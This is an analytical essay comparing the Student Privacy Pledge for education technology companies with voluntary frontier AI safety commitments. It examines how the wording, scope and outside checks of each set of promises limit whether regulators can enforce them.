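# Student data privacy pledges and the enforceability of voluntary AI commitments

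## The two sets of promises and what it means to enforce them

The Student Privacy Pledge was a voluntary promise by American education technology companies about how they would treat school pupils' personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank on data practices, and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association, wrote it in 2014. Nearly 500 companies signed it before FPF retired it in April 2025. No law required companies to sign, but FPF and SIIA maintained from the start that regulators could enforce the pledge against those that did.

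Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have made similar public promises about safety, first to the White House, then to the governments behind a summit in Seoul, and also in their own documents. Those promises are still in effect. The Pledge has ended, so its full history is a useful case for anyone studying what makes a company keep a voluntary promise.

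### What schools had handed over by 2014

By the early 2010s most American school districts ran part of their work on outside companies' servers. Fordham CLIP's *Privacy and Cloud Computing in Public Schools*, a study that a research centre at Fordham University released in December 2013, used public records laws to collect the contracts of a national sample of districts. It found that 95% of them relied on such services, for jobs as different as analysing pupils' performance, guidance, cafeteria payments and transport planning. The paperwork was thin. Fewer than 25% of the agreements specified why the district was disclosing pupils' information, and fewer than 7% restricted the vendor from selling or marketing it. Many let the vendor change the terms without notice. Only a quarter of districts told parents that they used these services at all. (Microsoft, soon to be one of the Pledge's first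 signatories, supported the study with a gift.)

Public anger focused on inBloom, a $100 million non-profit data platform funded mainly by the Gates Foundation. It launched in February 2013 with the backing of nine states, which together had over 11 million pupils, and aimed to combine records that schools kept in incompatible systems. EdWeek Market Brief's *Student-Privacy Pledge for Ed-Tech Providers Draws Praise, Criticism* put the planned total at up to 400 pieces of information per pupil. Opponents in New York circulated a list of what they thought companies would see: each child's name, address and photo, marks and test results, race and economic background, and files on health, discipline and special needs. State after state withdrew, and in April 2014 inBloom announced that it would close. *The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017), which drew on interviews with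 18 people who had worked on or around the project, attributes the failure to the public's low tolerance for risk and inBloom's failure to explain what the platform was good for. It also credits the affair with prompting more than 400 state bills and the industry's pledge.

In the spring of 2014, Google acknowledged that it scanned the email of millions of pupils who used its free school software. Plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit accused it of building profiles that could serve advertisers. At the end of April, Google said it had stopped all scanning for advertising. In *Google Amends Terms for Scanning User Data*, Molnar (2014) quoted Joel Reidenberg, the law professor who had directed the Fordham study, who called the change a positive step but pointed out that Google could reverse it at any time.

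Two federal laws already protected some student data. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) protects schools' education records and generally requires a district to keep direct control of student data it gives a vendor. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires online services that collect data from children under 13 to notify parents and get their verifiable consent, as the Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) sets out. The laws left a large gap because FERPA's duties fall on the school and COPPA covers only children under 13. What a vendor could do with a fifteen-year-old's records depended heavily on the contract, and the Fordham researchers had just shown how little the contracts contained.

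State legislatures were trying to fill the gap. The Data Quality Campaign's *Student Data Privacy Legislation* (2016) counted 110 student privacy bills in 36 states in 2014, of which 24 became law in 21 states. California's governor signed two bills restricting education technology companies about a week before the Pledge appeared.

### How the Pledge began, and its twelve commitments

Two members of Congress, the Democrat Jared Polis and the Republican Luke Messer, convened the meeting that led to the pledge. FPF and SIIA drafted the text with guidance from companies and educators' organisations, and launched it on 7 October 2014. The Future of Privacy Forum's *K-12 Student Privacy Pledge Announced* (2014) lists 14 first signatories, including Microsoft, the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, the classroom network Edmodo and the school photography company Lifetouch. The national parent-teacher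 association and the national association of school boards supported the pledge. Google and Apple had not signed, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy noted the next day in *Microsoft and Other Leading K-12 School Service Providers Pledge*.

The text, which a school board's copy of the *K-12 School Service Provider Pledge to Safeguard Student Privacy* preserves, took effect on 1 January 2015. It has six things a signatory will not do and six things it will. In plain words, a signatory promised not to:

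- collect, keep, use or share pupils' personal information beyond what school purposes require, unless the parent or pupil authorises it;
- sell that information;
- use information from a school service to target advertisements at pupils on the basis of their behaviour;
- build a personal profile of a pupil, except for school purposes or with the parent's or pupil's authorisation;
- make material changes to its consumer privacy policy without prominent notice and a choice for the account holder;
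- knowingly keep the information longer than school purposes require, again unless the parent or pupil authorises it.

And it promised to:

- collect, use, share and retain the information only for purposes that the school, teacher, parent or pupil had authorised;
- disclose clearly, in contracts or privacy policies, what it collects and why;
- support parents and pupils who want to see the information and correct it;
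- run a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect it;
- bind its own vendors to the same commitments;
- let a company that buys or merges with it keep the information only if the successor accepts the same commitments.

The Pledge went further than FERPA in one respect. Its sponsors meant it to apply whether or not the data counted as part of an "educational record", and whether or not the company had a formal contract with the school. Covering companies without contracts matters a good deal when a teacher can assign an app without asking anyone.

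The Pledge also seems to have been partly an attempt to keep legislators away. SIIA argued at the time that privacy rules could be modernised without new legislation, and Messer said in the launch release that the principles would inform the debate about "what, if any, legislative remedy may be needed". The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) later denied, in *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025), that the Pledge was ever a replacement for updated law. These accounts can both be true, since the two sponsors may have had different aims.

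The Pledge gained signatories slowly for three months and then quickly. It had 32 two weeks after the launch and 75 on 12 January 2015, the day President Obama endorsed it in a speech at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The White House's *Safeguarding American Consumers & Families* (2015) presented it alongside a proposed Student Digital Privacy Act, which would have barred companies from selling pupils' data for purposes unrelated to education. Obama (2015), in *Remarks at the Federal Trade Commission Constitution Center*, also threatened that the administration would make sure schools and parents knew which companies had not signed. Google, which had at first declined, signed within two weeks. Cavanagh (2015), in *Google Commits to Pledge on Student-Data Privacy*, put the total at 91 by then, and Ascione reported 108 soon afterwards. The Future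 of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge Reaches 200 Signatories* (2015) reported 200 in November. The last count on the Pledge's website, in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge Signatories*, was 498.

The president's threat applied to companies that did not sign, and he gave no comparable warning to companies that signed and then broke their promises. In January 2015, a company worried about its reputation could therefore remove that worry by signing, whatever it later did with the data.

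### What the frontier AI companies have promised

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had accepted eight voluntary AI commitments. Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, groups the eight commitments under three duties.

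Two of the eight AI commitments concern product safety. Companies would have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and would share information about risks with governments and each other. Two more concern security. Companies would protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four concern public trust. Companies would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

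The second layer dates from 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, when the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These cover risk management, accountable governance and public transparency. Unlike the White House list, they also include a promise that, in the extreme case, a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot sufficiently mitigate the risks. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the online reference site Longterm Wiki gives the total as 20.

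Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. These frameworks are the third layer, and some predate the Seoul text. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company writes its own framework, which names capabilities the company regards as dangerous, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them. The company then commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches the threshold for one of these capabilities.

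Who writes the promises differs from layer to layer. Governments back the White House and Seoul lists. A company writes the promises in its own safety framework, usually runs the tests, and decides whether it has passed.

### Three meanings of "enforceable"

People who called the Pledge enforceable and people who doubted it were often talking about different things, so it helps to ask who would enforce it.

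The sponsor is one possible enforcer. FPF published the list of signatories and invited schools to look for the Pledge's logo on a company's products, so it could strike a company from the list and ask for the logo back. It could do little more, because a think tank cannot fine anyone or order a company to delete data. The 2014 text also gave FPF no duties, and it contains no clause on monitoring, complaints or removal. The AI commitments are weaker still on this point. Wang and colleagues observe that nobody created a mechanism to monitor how companies carried out their promises to the White House. A company's own safety framework has no sponsor other than the company.

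The Pledge's sponsors expected a public authority to enforce it. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in commerce, and state attorneys general enforce similar state statutes. The theory is that a company that signs the Pledge makes a public statement about its conduct. If the company then acts differently, and the statement mattered to the schools or parents who relied on it, the company has misled them. The FTC or an attorney general can then bring a claim for deception, even where no privacy law forbids the conduct itself.

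Jules Polonetsky, director of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), said in *President Obama Backs FPF-SIIA Student Privacy Pledge* (2015) that the Pledge created "an immediate and enforceable legal code" for its signatories. That is too strong. An October 2014 explainer on FPF's own resource site, Student Privacy Compass' *What is the Student Privacy Pledge?*, was more careful. It acknowledged that sceptics might call the Pledge empty words because it was not legally binding, and answered that the FTC had charged companies over false public statements before.

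Khaliah Barnes of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, accepted the legal theory when EdWeek Market Brief asked her about it at the launch. But she objected that the FTC would have to proceed company by company and could not reach the many firms that had not signed. Leonie Haimson, who had led the New York campaign against inBloom, wanted legal requirements for parental consent instead. The statute also limits enforcement, since the FTC may decline any case and parents cannot sue under Section 5. "Legally enforceable" was accurate if it meant that an official could act, but a parent reading the phrase on a company's website might easily have thought that enforcement was certain.

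The last candidate is a contract partner, usually the school district that buys the service. If the district writes a promise into the contract and the company breaks it, the district can terminate the agreement or claim damages without waiting for a regulator. The Pledge alone did not create this right, because a promise to the public is not an agreement with any particular district. However, a signed agreement file from the Student Data Privacy Consortium (2024), whose standard contracts many districts use, contains the text of the Pledge's 2020 version. Whether a district could sue on that text would depend on how the rest of the agreement refers to it. AI companies also have contract partners, such as the businesses and government agencies that buy access to their models, but a buyer can hold a company only to what the contract contains.

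### When a promise is worth keeping

Each of these routes matters to a company only so far as it changes what breaking the promise costs. Suppose that keeping a promise costs the company an amount *c*, in lost revenue or extra work. If the company breaks it, there is a probability *p* that someone notices and acts, and in that case the company suffers a loss *L*: a settlement, legal fees, cancelled contracts, damage to its name. With probability 1 − *p* nothing happens. The expected cost of breaking the promise is therefore *p* × *L*, and a company that looks only at its money keeps the promise when

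*c* ≤ *p* × *L*.

In an example with invented figures, a company that sells reading software to schools could earn $2 million by letting advertisers target pupils according to what they read, so *c* is $2 million. If caught, it would lose $20 million in school contracts and legal costs. Keeping the promise pays as long as *p* is at least 10%, since 10% of $20 million is $2 million.

If *p* is 1%, the expected cost of a breach falls to $200,000, a tenth of what the company gains. Doubling the penalty, so that *L* is $40 million, raises the expected cost to only $400,000, because each extra dollar of penalty adds one cent to it. For the expected cost to match the gain through penalties alone, *L* would have to reach $200 million.

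But the company may not have $200 million. If it is worth $50 million in all, it cannot lose more than that, whatever a court orders, so at a *p* of 1% its expected cost is at most $500,000. Unless *p* is at least 4% (2 divided by 50), no increase in *L* will make the penalty large enough for this company. Raising *p* from 1% to 10%, however, solves the problem at the original penalty.

The probability *p* is the chance that someone notices the breach multiplied by the chance that someone then acts on it, and different people control the two. If the chance of notice is 20% and the chance of action after notice is 5%, *p* is 1%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 5%, which is still too low when the loss is $20 million. A regulator who acted on every breach that was noticed would raise *p* to 20%, which is enough, but only if the chance of notice stays at 20%. If no outsider can see inside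 the company, the regulator's willingness to act does not help.

The model leaves out that some companies keep promises because their staff believe in them, and that the loss *L* can occur without legal action. Student Privacy Compass mentions "App Store death", the collapse of a product's reputation after public criticism. The model also doesn't specify the size of *c*, which may differ sharply between the two sets of promises. At the launch, FPF and SIIA said that the Pledge detailed "ongoing industry practices" that met and went beyond federal requirements. The Pledge's website later described the commitments as a concise statement of existing federal law and guidance. For a company that was already doing all this, *c* was close to zero, so its good behaviour after signing is weak evidence that the Pledge had any force. Companies for which some commitment was expensive provide better evidence.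 Among the AI promises, the Seoul undertaking not to deploy a model is expensive almost by design, since a company that holds back a finished model gives up the revenue and may fall behind a rival that releases its own.

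## How the wording limits what can be enforced

Before a regulator can act on a broken promise, someone has to show that the company broke it, and that often depends on definitions. The Pledge's twelve commitments are short and fairly clear, and were followed by notes and definitions. Proctortrack's *Privacy Pledge*, an exam-monitoring company's copy of the original text, reproduces these in full. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, became the Pledge's most persistent critic because of these notes and definitions. In October 2016 EFF wrote that it generally liked the twelve commitments, but that the definitions kept them from protecting student data.

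### Which products counted

A signatory made its promises only as a "school service provider". Under the 2014 text, this meant a company when it provided an app, online service or website that was "both designed and marketed" for American elementary and secondary schools and that pupils used at the direction of school staff. The definition expressly excluded general audience software, so a company with ten products, only one of them built for schools, made promises about that product alone.

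The Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements* (2020) lists the belief that the Pledge covers all of a signatory's products among the most common misunderstandings. The mistake is easy to make because the Pledge's logo identified companies, not particular products. It was also unclear whether the Pledge covered hardware. EFF read the definition as leaving out laptops and tablets, since it mentions only apps, services and websites, but FPF's 2020 post describes signatories as companies that design and market "services and devices" for schools.

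The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) gave a reasonable defence of the narrow scope in *Student Privacy Pledge Loopholes?*, its 2016 reply to EFF. It pointed out that state laws draw the same line, including California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA). A vendor of a general product may not know that a school uses it, and FPF thought it unfair to make that vendor redesign the product. This argument is convincing for the maker of a word processor, but less so for a company that issues accounts to pupils through their school and can see when they use them.

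The 2020 rewrite made it harder to tell which services the pledge covers. Its definition first includes any service "marketed" for schools, without requiring that it be "designed" for them, but then excludes general software "not designed and marketed for schools". The opening words would cover an app built for public libraries and later advertised to schools, but the exclusion seems to remove it. Ferrari, lead author on EFF's 2021 critique, raised this problem about Beanstack, a reading app whose maker had signed, and noted that FPF's own FAQ required a product to be designed for education.

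### Which data, and for what purposes

The 2014 Pledge protected "student personal information", which it defined as personally identifiable information plus other data that a company collects and keeps on individuals and links to such information. It did not define "personally identifiable". EFF feared that a company could therefore keep a student's search history as long as it did not attach the student's name. FPF called this implausible because student privacy laws define the term broadly and any reasonable reading would include indirect clues that could identify a child. FPF's reading was probably the better one, but FPF acknowledged that the FTC had the authority to interpret the text, so FPF's reading did not bind signatories.

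In 2020 FPF replaced the term with "student PII" (personally identifiable information), borrowed its meaning from SOPIPA, and added that it does not include "de-identified information". Ferrari found the borrowed definition partly circular because SOPIPA uses the phrase "personally identifiable information" without defining it, a fault FPF itself had criticised. The text does not define "de-identified information" at all. Suppose a company builds a detailed profile of a pupil and then replaces the name with an ID number. If the company says the profile is de-identified and a parent disagrees, a regulator cannot settle the dispute from the text. Removing names may also do little to protect students' privacy. A speaker at the FTC's student privacy workshop in 2017 warned that students are easy to re-identify when companies collect and keep so much data.

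The Pledge's permitted purposes were also flexible. Signatories could use pupils' data for "authorized educational/school purposes", defined as work that a school or teacher customarily directs and that the school's own employees would otherwise do. The definition's examples include the "development and improvement of products/services intended for educational/school use". A company that used pupils' essays to improve its essay-marking software could therefore say it was serving a school purpose, even though it would sell the improved software to other schools.

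Permission from a parent or pupil lifted the limits on collecting and retaining data and on building profiles. Ferrari objected that a company can obtain it through default settings that few people change, and that a family can hardly refuse when the whole class depends on the product. A school can also authorise a purpose without asking parents.

The commitment to "not sell student personal information" had none of these qualifications. EFF's *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2017), a submission to the FTC, applied it to the College Board, a signatory that charged for information about pupils who had opted in to its Student Search Service. Under most of the other clauses, the opt-in might have been a good defence. The clause on selling had no exception for consent, so the only question left was whether the College Board "sold" the information, which an outsider could investigate.

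The security commitment is at the other extreme. Signatories promised a "reasonably designed" security programme with safeguards "appropriate to the sensitivity of the information", but they did not promise encryption, an outside audit or a deadline for repairing known flaws. A data theft doesn't prove that a company broke this commitment, since a reasonable programme can fail. To show a violation, someone would have to learn what the company's safeguards were and persuade a regulator that they were unreasonable. Ferrari made a similar complaint about two commitments that FPF added in 2020, to provide "resources" on privacy and to "incorporate privacy and security" in product development. Neither sets a minimum, so a company could claim to meet them with a manual and a privacy policy.

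The news site PogoWasRight.org republished the 2021 critique by Ferrari, Cope and colleagues and asked FPF for a response. Amelia Vance, who led FPF's work on youth and education, replied that the Pledge worked because it put key legal requirements in simple terms that parents, teachers and schools could understand, and that it had given advocates and attorneys general new opportunities for enforcement. Writing for that audience explains why the twelve commitments were short, but it does not explain why the small print left "de-identified" undefined, since few parents would have read the small print anyway.

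### The complaint against Google

EFF had already tried to enforce the wording. On 1 December 2015, its lawyers Cardozo and Cope (2015) asked the FTC to act against Google in *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*. Google had signed in January and displayed the Pledge's logo on its education website. It supplied schools with inexpensive Chromebook laptops and a free software suite, then named Google Apps for Education.

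Much of the publicity concerned Chrome Sync, a feature that copies a user's browser data to Google's servers so that the same bookmarks and settings appear on any device. With Sync on, Google stored a pupil's entire browsing history, bookmarks, installed extensions and passwords. Sync was on by default on Chromebooks, including those Google sold to schools, but off by default in Chrome on other computers. Google told EFF in correspondence that it also used this data, in aggregated and anonymised form, to improve its products.

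The complaint also alleged that Google recorded what pupils did on services outside the education suite, such as YouTube, while they were logged in to their school accounts, and that Google's settings allowed school administrators to let other websites track a pupil's physical location. Cardozo and Cope cited the commitments on collection, personal profiles and retention. In a clarification the next day, EFF said that the tracking outside the suite was its main concern. EFF argued that when a pupil used Google Maps in a geography lesson, Google treated the activity as ordinary consumer use even though it knew the account belonged to a pupil.

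Google replied that its tools complied with the law and the Pledge. It said it used each pupil's identifiable Sync data only to provide features to that pupil, and removed all information about individuals before using the rest. If the combined data showed that millions of people were visiting a broken page, for instance, Google could move that page down in its search results. It added that schools could switch Sync off and controlled access to the additional services.

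The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) took Google's side within a day. Its director, Polonetsky, said in a statement that the complaint had no merit. He said that many schools relied on Sync because pupils shared laptops, and that he understood that Google did not use the data for behavioural advertising and that the data was aggregated and anonymous in all other uses. He also told MediaPost (*Digital Rights Group Accuses Google Of Violating Student Privacy Promises*) that the Pledge did not apply when pupils watched YouTube at home for non-school purposes. FPF had an interest here, since its funders included Google, as Doran (2015) noted in *Complaint Accuses Google of Breaking Student-Privacy Pledge*.

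The two sides did disagree about one fact, whether Google used pupils' activity to target advertisements on its consumer services. They largely agreed about how Chrome Sync worked. What divided them was whether the Pledge's words covered it:

- **Is YouTube a school service when a pupil uses a school account?** EFF thought so, because the pupil had the account only for school. SIIA, the Pledge's other sponsor, answered no, since YouTube is a general audience product whichever account someone uses.
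- **Does the Pledge restrict the use of anonymised data?** Cardozo and Cope argued that the data was personal when Google collected it, so removing names later could not undo the breach. Google could answer that it collected the data to run Sync for the pupil, and that what it used afterwards was no longer personal information.
- **Is improving a product a school purpose?** The definition allows improvements to products for schools. Moving a broken page down in Google's search results improves a product for everyone.
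- **Who had to give permission?** Cardozo told NPR's *Google Hit With A Student Privacy Complaint* (2015) that Google had "promised to ask first" and had not done so. Google and FPF pointed to the school administrator, who controlled the settings.

On the text alone, Google seems to have had the stronger position on YouTube, because the definition excludes a company when it acts as a general software provider. EFF's best argument came from deception law, under which the FTC asks whether a statement is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A parent who saw the logo and read the first commitment might reasonably have believed that it covered everything a child did on a school account. The FTC could have decided whether the definition mattered more than a parent's impression.

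The FTC never publicly did. "We never heard from the FTC about the complaint," EFF's lawyers wrote almost two years later. We can't tell from its silence whether the FTC agreed with Google, doubted that it could win, or had other priorities. EFF had asked it to make Google either destroy the data or withdraw from the Pledge, but neither happened. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of notice was close to 100%, because Google had confirmed much of its conduct in writing, but the chance of FTC action turned out to be zero.

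The complaint still had some effect. *Mississippi Attorney General Sues Google Over Student-Data Privacy* (Herold, 2017) reports that Senator Al Franken asked Google for an explanation, and that Google acknowledged collecting and mining the data of pupils who moved from the education suite to its consumer services. Google said publicly that it did not use this data to target advertisements at pupils. EFF called this a change in policy, "or at least a clarification". When Mississippi's attorney general invoked the Pledge in a lawsuit in January 2017, FPF again defended Google by pointing to the Pledge's scope. FPF's *The Student Privacy Pledge is a Binding Legal Commitment* describes YouTube, Maps and Blogger as "not covered by the Pledge".

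The 2020 rewrite of the pledge mostly favoured companies on anonymised data. It added an exception for de-identified information, so future signatories could rely on the pledge's text to make the argument that Google and FPF had made in 2015.

### Scope and thresholds in the AI commitments

The White House commitments have a scope problem much like that of the term "school service provider". Several apply only to certain models, and Wang and colleagues quote two versions of the limit. The July 2023 version covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment".

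The difference between the July and September wordings is large for a company whose models trail the industry's best. Suppose everyone accepted a single capability index, on which the best released model in the industry scores 100 and a smaller company's best model scores 70. If the smaller company then releases a model that scores 85, the September wording covers it because it beats the company's previous best, but the July wording does not because it falls short of the industry's best.

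Both versions leave gaps. If the leading company releases a cheaper model that scores 97, neither version covers it, even if a hundred times as many people will use it. A model that is weak in general but unusually good at designing viruses might not be covered either, because the test is whether it is more powerful "overall". The companies did not adopt an index, so each could decide for itself what "more powerful" meant. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, almost every leading model since then is covered, but if the comparison moves with the industry, the July wording covers only models that surpass every existing model.

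Wang and colleagues concluded that the commitments contain no "decidable criteria" for whether a company has done enough. To score the companies, they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the original wording. This helped more where the wording described an action, such as offering rewards for reports of vulnerabilities, than where the verb was vague. For example, two careful readers of the same company documents could easily disagree on the question of whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams.

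The Seoul promise is much stronger. It commits a company not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep the model's risks below thresholds, which are points fixed in advance beyond which a risk becomes unacceptable. According to the UK government's announcement, each company's framework would describe when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", with input from trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate". Lawyers at Freshfields spelled out that the company itself decides when a risk is intolerable.

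The prohibition is absolute, but the company decides when it applies. A company that sets its threshold very high, or defines it in terms that no test can measure, can keep this promise without ever holding back a model. An outsider can criticise the threshold but can't easily show a breach. Even detailed frameworks leave room for argument, as the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex showed. By contrast, anyone could check whether a company had published its framework by the Seoul deadline.

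### The Paris Call, and one clause rewritten

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and AI companies signed another declaration at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) made it public that evening. Lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Stanciuc also reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth.

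In the declaration, developers promise to support the evaluation of their models by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no outside testing could change nothing and argue that it had kept this promise. The declaration also sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

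Another clause in the same declaration is firmer. It commits developers to mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use, and it does not include the qualifier "where appropriate." It sets no date either, but an inspector could at least ask a company to demonstrate the mechanism.

The testing clause could have been written so that two outsiders would agree on whether a company had kept it. One possible version, with invented numbers, is:

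> The company will not offer a model to customers under a new name or version number until an evaluator on the attached list has had 20 working days of access to it and has tested it for the dangers named in the annex. The company may not own any part of the evaluator. On the day of release, the company will publish the evaluator's name, the dates of access and the evaluator's own summary, and will mark every passage it has removed.

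Under the original wording, people could disagree about whether a particular model needed a test, who was qualified to do it, and whether answering a few of an evaluator's questions counted as support. The new version replaces those judgements with a version number, a list and a count of days. It also drops the phrase about existing practices, because a promise to continue as before adds nothing. An outsider can check compliance using only the release page, the list and the published summary. If the summary is missing on release day, the company has broken the promise, and a regulator does not have to decide what was appropriate.

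The rewritten clause follows Wang and colleagues' recommendation that a commitment specify its goal and what evidence would be enough to show completion. The clause still has weaknesses, since a company could put a much stronger model behind an old version number, or give the evaluator 20 days with too little computing power to learn anything.

### What precision costs

Those weaknesses are part of a serious argument against precise wording. When a rule spells out what to do, a company can do only that, even where the rule's purpose plainly requires something else. It may also focus on passing the listed tests instead of reducing the danger. A broad standard such as "reasonably designed" at least lets a regulator reject a bad security programme that satisfies every item on a checklist.

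Precise rules also become outdated. Ferrari, who wanted a minimum standard for de-identified data, conceded that such standards are hard to draft and that techniques for re-identifying people will improve. The problem is worse in AI because an annex of dangerous capabilities written in 2023 could omit the ones that matter most in 2026. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures have the advantage of letting companies try different approaches.

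Strict wording could also reduce the number of companies willing to sign. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2015), a Washington think tank, warned that even attacks like EFF's complaint could drive companies away from voluntary pledges. It called the complaint baseless and urged the FTC to dismiss it publicly.

These are good reasons to keep some terms broad, especially those describing the content of a safety test, because what counts as a dangerous capability will change and evaluators need room to respond. They apply much less to whether a test took place before release, who carried it out and whether the results are public. A pledge can specify these in terms that will not become outdated. Terms that will become outdated can go in the annex, which would lapse after a year unless the signatories renew or replace it.

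A broad standard also needs someone to interpret it. The word "reasonable" works in court because judges rule on it repeatedly and companies learn from the rulings. The Pledge relied on the FTC for this, and FPF explicitly left interpretation of the text to the agency. The FTC never ruled on EFF's complaint, so other signatories did not learn from it whether the Pledge covered YouTube when students used it through school accounts.

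## What outside checks found about companies that signed the student data pledge

EFF's complaint concerned one company, and by 2020 more than 400 had signed the Pledge. Outsiders who checked whether the others kept their promises examined different things. Some read the companies' privacy policies, while others recorded what an app sent from a pupil's device and which companies received it. Almost nobody outside the companies saw what happened to the data once it reached their servers. These kinds of evidence can conflict, because a company can publish an excellent policy and still sell an app that violates it, and a company whose app sends very little data can still never delete anything.

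### What FPF checked when a company applied

A company was asked on the application form to report which parts of its privacy policy matched each part of the Pledge, according to *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing* (Keith, Giboney and colleagues, 2025), an investigation with Utah's state board of education. FPF then read the policy and the terms of service and, if they did not fit the Pledge, worked with the company to change them. In testimony to a House committee, Vance (2018) described FPF as the Pledge's gatekeeper.

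The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a sponsor of the Pledge, does not seem to have admitted every company that applied. In 2020 it reported well over 1,000 applications since June 2016 and 436 signatories in all. The Pledge already had 200 signatories in November 2015, so the list grew by about 236 while FPF received more than four times as many applications. These figures don't give a rejection rate, because some companies may have applied twice and some signatories probably merged or closed.

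FPF also reported that nearly every applicant altered its "privacy practices and/or policies" to join. If so, joining took most companies at least some effort, which is a little surprising given that the sponsors had described the commitments in 2014 as "ongoing industry practices". But "and/or" could cover both a company that switched off an advertising tracker and one that only deleted the sentence reserving its right to use one. FPF did not say how many companies changed their practices and how many changed only their policies. Even so, a clearer policy gives a regulator something more definite to enforce.

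FPF did not test the apps. Keith and colleagues write that the Pledge's originators did not verify signatories' practices, and FPF stated that the Pledge was not a third-party audit. FPF also did not regularly audit companies after they joined. When it learned of a complaint, it contacted the company and usually tried to bring it back into compliance. FPF therefore relied largely on outsiders to learn what signatories did after joining, though those outsiders had less access to the companies than FPF did.

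Some schools may have treated the Pledge as a substitute for vetting vendors. When it retired the Pledge, the Future of Privacy Forum told schools that their duty to vet vendors "has always been more than checking for a pledge". In Utah, Keith and colleagues found a few apps, including EVERFI K-12, Bloomz and Mathigon, that schools appeared to have approved based on the Pledge alone. Most of the signatories' apps in the state also had a contract.

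### A second reading of the policies

Pfeffer-Gillett (2018), in *Peeling Back the Student Privacy Pledge*, independently repeated FPF's exercise on companies that had already signed. He took a sample of the more than 300 signatories at the time, compared their privacy policies and terms of service with the Pledge, and concluded that noncompliance "may be a significant and prevalent issue". He also thought that users could do little about it and that the FTC was best placed to act.

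FPF's review should have caught such conflicts. Companies may have rewritten their policies after joining, when nobody was routinely rereading them. Or Pfeffer-Gillett and FPF may have interpreted the same clauses differently, which the loose definition of a school purpose makes easy.

A dispute over Canvas, a learning platform from the signatory Instructure, shows how hard such disagreements are to settle. In *Student Privacy Pledge delivers neither privacy nor enforcement*, a 2020 opinion piece in The Hill, the privacy lawyer Joel Schwarz pointed to a passage in Instructure's policy about sharing data with services such as Google Analytics, including which sites people had used before they came to Canvas. He argued that schools don't need that information. Instructure replied that it does not disclose student information to target advertisements, which answers one of his objections but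 leaves open whether the collection itself went too far. The Hill also had to revise the piece to address the correct Instructure policy, and parents are likely to have more trouble than a privacy lawyer in finding the right document.

Schwarz added that Common Sense, a non-profit that rates children's media and technology, had given Canvas a "warning" score of 63. We can't tell from one signatory's score whether signatories did better or worse than other companies.

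Pfeffer-Gillett's finding, which is based on companies' written policies, could overstate the misconduct, because a company whose terms allow it to share data may never have shared any. It could also understate the misconduct, because a company that breaks the Pledge has good reason not to put that in writing. Parents mostly had to work through the documents themselves. Alim, Cardozo and colleagues surveyed families for EFF in 2016 and examined the 152 services the families named. They found that schools gave families little notice or help.

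### Porterfield's login test

Tony Porterfield, a software engineer at Cisco and a parent, ran the earliest test of signatories' products in early 2015, which required only a web browser and some training. EdSurge's *How Companies Respond to Allegations About Student Data Privacy* (2015) recounts that he had already exposed weak security at Edmodo and the reading site Raz-Kids. He examined the roughly 60 signatories whose websites had logins for pupils, teachers or parents. About a fifth, some 12 companies, did not encrypt the login, according to Benton Institute's *Data Security Gaps in an Industry Student Privacy Pledge*, a summary of the New York Times report on his work. Without encryption, someone on the same wireless network may be able to read a password as it is sent, though there was no sign that hackers had done so.

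The sponsors' response made this result more useful than its size suggests. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Student Privacy Pledge and Security*, FPF and SIIA stated that a service holding sensitive student data must encrypt login passwords or protect them equally well. That gave the Pledge's vague security commitment one definite requirement that anyone with the right skills could check.

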